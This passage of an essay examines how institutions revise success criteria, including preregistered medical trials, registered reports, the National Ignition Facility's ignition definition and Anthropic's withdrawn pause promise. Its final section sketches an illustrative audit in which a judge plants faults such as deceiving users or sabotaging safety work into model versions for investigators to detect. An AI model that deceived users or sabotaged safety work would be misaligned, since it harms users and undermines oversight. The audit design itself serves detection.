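| Change | Easier? | Announced before the result? | Old measure reported? | Reasons apart from a miss? | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, 1969: control where eradication was not feasible | Yes | No, eradication was already failing | Eradication stayed as a distant ideal | Partly; mosquitoes had become resistant | World Health Assembly |
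| Genome, 2003: goal given as 95 percent of the gene-containing regions | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly; some gaps were beyond the technology | The institute leading the project |
| Leprosy, 2005: fewer searches and stricter registration | Yes | Yes | Only under the new rules | For some of the changes | WHO and programme managers |
| Polio, 2022: vaccine-derived type 2 added to the goal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The programme itself |
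| Polio, 2024: later dates | Yes | No, the 2023 deadline had passed | Only the latest dates | No, the miss was the reason | The programme's oversight board |

The leprosy directives do well on the question of timing and badly on almost all the others, so no single answer is enough to judge a revision. Polio's new dates do poorly on several questions, but nobody could mistake a later date for success. The questions are therefore most useful when a criterion or a measurement changes.

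### When the answers conflict

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is harder to judge. The company made the change openly, but it was revising its own promise in a way that made success easier. It had not said that the old policy was about to force it to stop.

The company's reason for withdrawing its promise, that pausing alone would achieve little, is difficult to judge. If the company had been certain of always having adequate safeguards, it would have had little cause to withdraw the promise, because the promise would never have taken effect. The reason therefore seems to depend on the safeguards being likely to fall short. But the same is true of any reason, good or bad, for withdrawing a conditional promise, since the promise matters only if its condition might be met.

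A more useful question is what Anthropic has learned since it made the promise. It already had rivals in 2023 and could have foreseen that they might not stop. If it has since changed its mind about how they would behave, it could publish the evidence. It could also keep reporting the old measure by stating for each new model whether the 2023 policy would have required a pause. Outsiders could then see how much the revision had mattered.

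### Fixing the outcome of a trial in advance

Medical trials provide some of the best evidence on what happens when researchers must set their criterion for success beforehand. A trial of a heart drug may record many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. Even if the drug does nothing, each outcome has about a 5 percent chance of looking statistically significant. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The real figure is lower because outcomes in the same patients tend to be correlated, but researchers who choose their main (or primary) outcome afterwards can still often find a success. Trial registries are meant to prevent this by having researchers enter their primary outcome in a public database, which records the date.

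*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

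Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall. Of the later trials, 64 percent used a placebo, against 60 percent of the earlier ones, so their comparisons were no tougher. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results if it had any effect. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the fall.

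Two details in their data support this caution. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes, compared with at most one of the later trials. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, outcome switching is unlikely to explain it, because researchers cannot easily redefine death. Also, 12 of the later trials had started before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers probably registered them partway through.

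Registration also works only if somebody compares the published paper with the entry. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, using the protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had disclosed the change, so they measured only undeclared changes.

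It found problems in 58 of the 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that were not labeled as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

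Editors at another of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers often find that a planned outcome was a poor choice. This is a good argument for allowing changes, which the project already did if researchers declared them. The *New England Journal* replied that readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. It also said that it lacked space to report every outcome, although papers routinely included new ones.

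The *Annals* editors made a stronger objection when they said that the discrepancies in one trial did not change its conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether each discrepancy mattered, so the figure of 58 does not measure how many trials misled doctors. An earlier review they cite gives some indication. Eight of its studies examined whether outcome switching favoured significant results, and found that it did in half of the trials.

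### Registered reports

A registered report goes further than a registry entry. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, and promises to publish the paper whatever they find. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, with an editor's approval, though they may still add unplanned analyses. The format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

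*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen papers from the ordinary literature. The results supported the first tested hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers, but in only 44 percent of the registered reports.

Honest analysis may not explain the whole gap. Journals also tend to reject negative results, and registered reports avoid this because journals accept them before the results are known. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt, such as a famous finding they suspect is false. But journal rejections and flexible analysis both hide failures from a funder trying to learn what works.

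Preregistered plans seem to achieve less when nobody enforces them. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among those that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5 percent of the preregistered studies and 56.7 percent of the others. The researchers call this difference negligible. In 69 percent of the preregistered papers with a hypothesis, the original plan contained no hypothesis or a different one.

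Larger differences appear in some fields without registered reports. *Study preregistration* compares studies from a registry run by a parapsychology unit with unregistered papers. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies and 95 of 204 in the unregistered ones. Many scientists think parapsychology has no real effects to find, so the gap may show how many positive results flexible analysis and selective publication can together produce.

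### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a rare example of a research mission that missed its deadline but later met its original criterion. The laser fires 192 beams at a small target that contains two forms of hydrogen as fuel. The aim was to compress the fuel until its atoms fused and the energy they released spread the reaction, a state called ignition.

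Specialists did not agree on exactly what counted as ignition. In 1997, before construction began, a committee of outside experts therefore adopted its own definition in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997). Ignition would mean a gain greater than one, where

gain = fusion energy released ÷ laser energy delivered to the target

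The committee also described two lesser milestones, neither of which it called ignition. At a gain of about 0.1, heat from the fusion reactions would double the temperature at the centre of the fuel. At about 0.3, the reaction would begin to spread outwards. The committee judged success "likely, but not guaranteed", according to the National Academies' *Executive Summary*.

The laboratory was supposed to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012. *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (Physics Today, 2012) reports that it was still short by a factor of about ten and had not reached the milestone at which fusion contributes significant heat. Donald Cook, an official at the agency that funded the work, told the magazine that "ignition was never the endgame" and that the real purpose was to keep the country's nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions.

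Cook had a point, because the 1997 review had also put that purpose first and had said the laser would be useful for it even without ignition. But about 80 percent of the laser's time over the previous two years had gone to ignition experiments. Cook did not deny the miss, but stressing the broader purpose afterwards made it sound less important. The agency, NNSA, admitted in its newsletter, which the facility's director quoted in a presentation that December (Moses, 2012), that the goal of ignition by 2012 "was not accomplished". Because of the miss, NNSA had to send Congress a plan and its best judgement of whether the laser could ever achieve ignition, according to its slides.

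A year later the wording became less strict. On 28 September 2013 an experiment released about 14 kilojoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of 1.8 megajoules, a gain of about 0.008. In an internal memo, the director, Edward Moses, wrote that the fuel had released more energy than it had received, and added, "This is called scientific break-even." *A muted milestone for the National Ignition Facility* (Kramer, 2013) reported that about 99 percent of the laser's energy was lost before it reached the fuel.

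*Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, a one-page rebuttal, traces the phrase through 40 years of earlier work, including Livermore's own, in which break-even meant a gain of one. Moses himself used it that way in 2007. By that definition, the 2013 experiment fell short by a factor of about 125.

This looks like quiet redefinition, because a familiar phrase took on an easier meaning after the result was known. However, the memo defined the phrase and still treated ignition as a future goal. News outlets were less careful. Clery (2013), in *Fusion "Breakthrough" at NIF?*, described how the BBC announced a milestone, other outlets called it a breakthrough, and a government shutdown kept the laboratory's press officers from correcting them. Michael Campbell, a former director of the facility, praised the experiment but worried about overhyping each step.

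Researchers who published similar results in 2014 used the term "fuel gain", which gave the weaker milestone its own name. Physics World's *Laser fusion passes milestone* (2014) used the same term and noted that ignition was still far off. By 2016, according to the American Institute of Physics, the funding agency was asking whether the laser in its existing form would reach ignition at all, rather than when.

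An experiment in August 2021 came much closer, with a gain of 0.72. This time there was a reasonable case for claiming success, since *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) credits the experiment with meeting the Lawson criterion, a test of whether fusion heats the fuel enough to sustain itself. But *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) shows that it did not meet the 1997 definition. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. The record for energy released has since risen to 8.6 megajoules.

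Ignition came ten years late, but it met the definition the committee had given. That definition was easy to defend because a reporter could check a claim in a minute by dividing one measurement by another. But it excluded the electricity needed to run the laser, and the 1997 committee had already said that this type of laser was too inefficient for a power station.

### What strict criteria cost

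The 2012 deadline may have been a mistake. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) reported that a review panel that year called it "often unrealistic" to demand a particular discovery by a set date and cost. The schedule had relied on computer models that turned out to be wrong. Physics Today's editorial *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016) argued that missing an "absurdly ambitious deadline" had overshadowed real progress.

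Rigid targets can also crowd out other work. Scientists who wanted the laser for weapons research had a sizeable backlog by the time the ignition campaign ended. If its managers had been free to change course earlier, they might have used the laser better.

Leaders who expect to be punished for missing a goal have a reason to set easier goals. The American target for cancer deaths among Black people in 2000 was a reduction of about 4 percent, which was easy to score but would have been a small achievement. A funder can reduce this problem by asking leaders to estimate their chance of meeting each goal. A director who publicly gives an ambitious goal a 40 percent chance of success does not break a promise by missing it, and the funder can check over many goals whether such estimates are accurate.

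A fixed test also gives people time to learn how to beat it. Researchers can beat a trial registry by entering several different plans and later choosing the one that fits their results. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

These costs are reasons to write better criteria and to allow open changes to them. They are weaker reasons to leave a criterion vague, because vague goals can also distort spending, as von Eschenbach's pledge did at the National Cancer Institute.

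### Rewriting a vague goal

Anthropic's aim for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 shows how much a goal must specify before it can be scored. The following version of the goal is only an illustration, and all its numbers are open to argument.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Date | The test ends on 31 December 2027. |
| Problem list | Anthropic publishes eight kinds of problem, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety work. An outside judge adds two more and keeps them secret. |
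| Hidden cases | The judge prepares 200 versions of a model: 100 with one problem each, ten of each kind, and 100 with none of these problems. |
| Threshold | Investigators correctly name the problem in at least 65 of the 100 faulty models, and in at least six of the ten for most kinds. They wrongly accuse no more than five of the sound ones. |
| Judge | A body that Anthropic does not control holds the cases, scores the answers and publishes the result. Its fee does not depend on the score. |
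| Changes | Anthropic may propose changes until the judge starts preparing cases. The judge decides, and publishes both versions. |
| Reporting a miss | Within 30 days Anthropic publishes the score beside its original sentence, explains what went wrong, and says whether it still thinks the goal is achievable. |

"Most" means more than half, but a pass mark of 51 out of 100 would let a mediocre method succeed by luck. Investigators who can find only half of such problems would reach 65 less than once in 500 attempts. With ten cases and a pass mark of seven, they would succeed 17 percent of the time. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but investigators may well find all or none of ten versions of one problem, so the threshold also requires success on most kinds of problem.

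The sound models are included to measure false accusations, since investigators could find every problem by accusing every model. Even wrongly accusing 5 percent of sound models may be too much. If one real model in 100 has a serious problem, a method with that error rate that finds 65 percent of problems would be right in only about 12 percent of its accusations. A developer could still use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but not which ones to scrap.

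The goal concerns interpretability, so a second team should attempt the same cases without seeing inside the models. If that team does equally well by asking the models questions, interpretability added little to the first team's success. Neither team should see the training documents, because access to them made one of the earlier exercises partly a text search. The judge should use each set of cases only once, so that nobody can tune a method to it.

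The judge could make the test more realistic by replacing some of the planted problems with faults that developers had found in real models and kept confidential. It could not include faults that nobody has found yet, but the planted and confidential ones would still test whether the investigators can find problems they were not told to look for.

Anthropic might reasonably object that this is narrower than what Amodei meant. It could then publish a test it considers fairer, but would have to do so before the judge prepares any cases.
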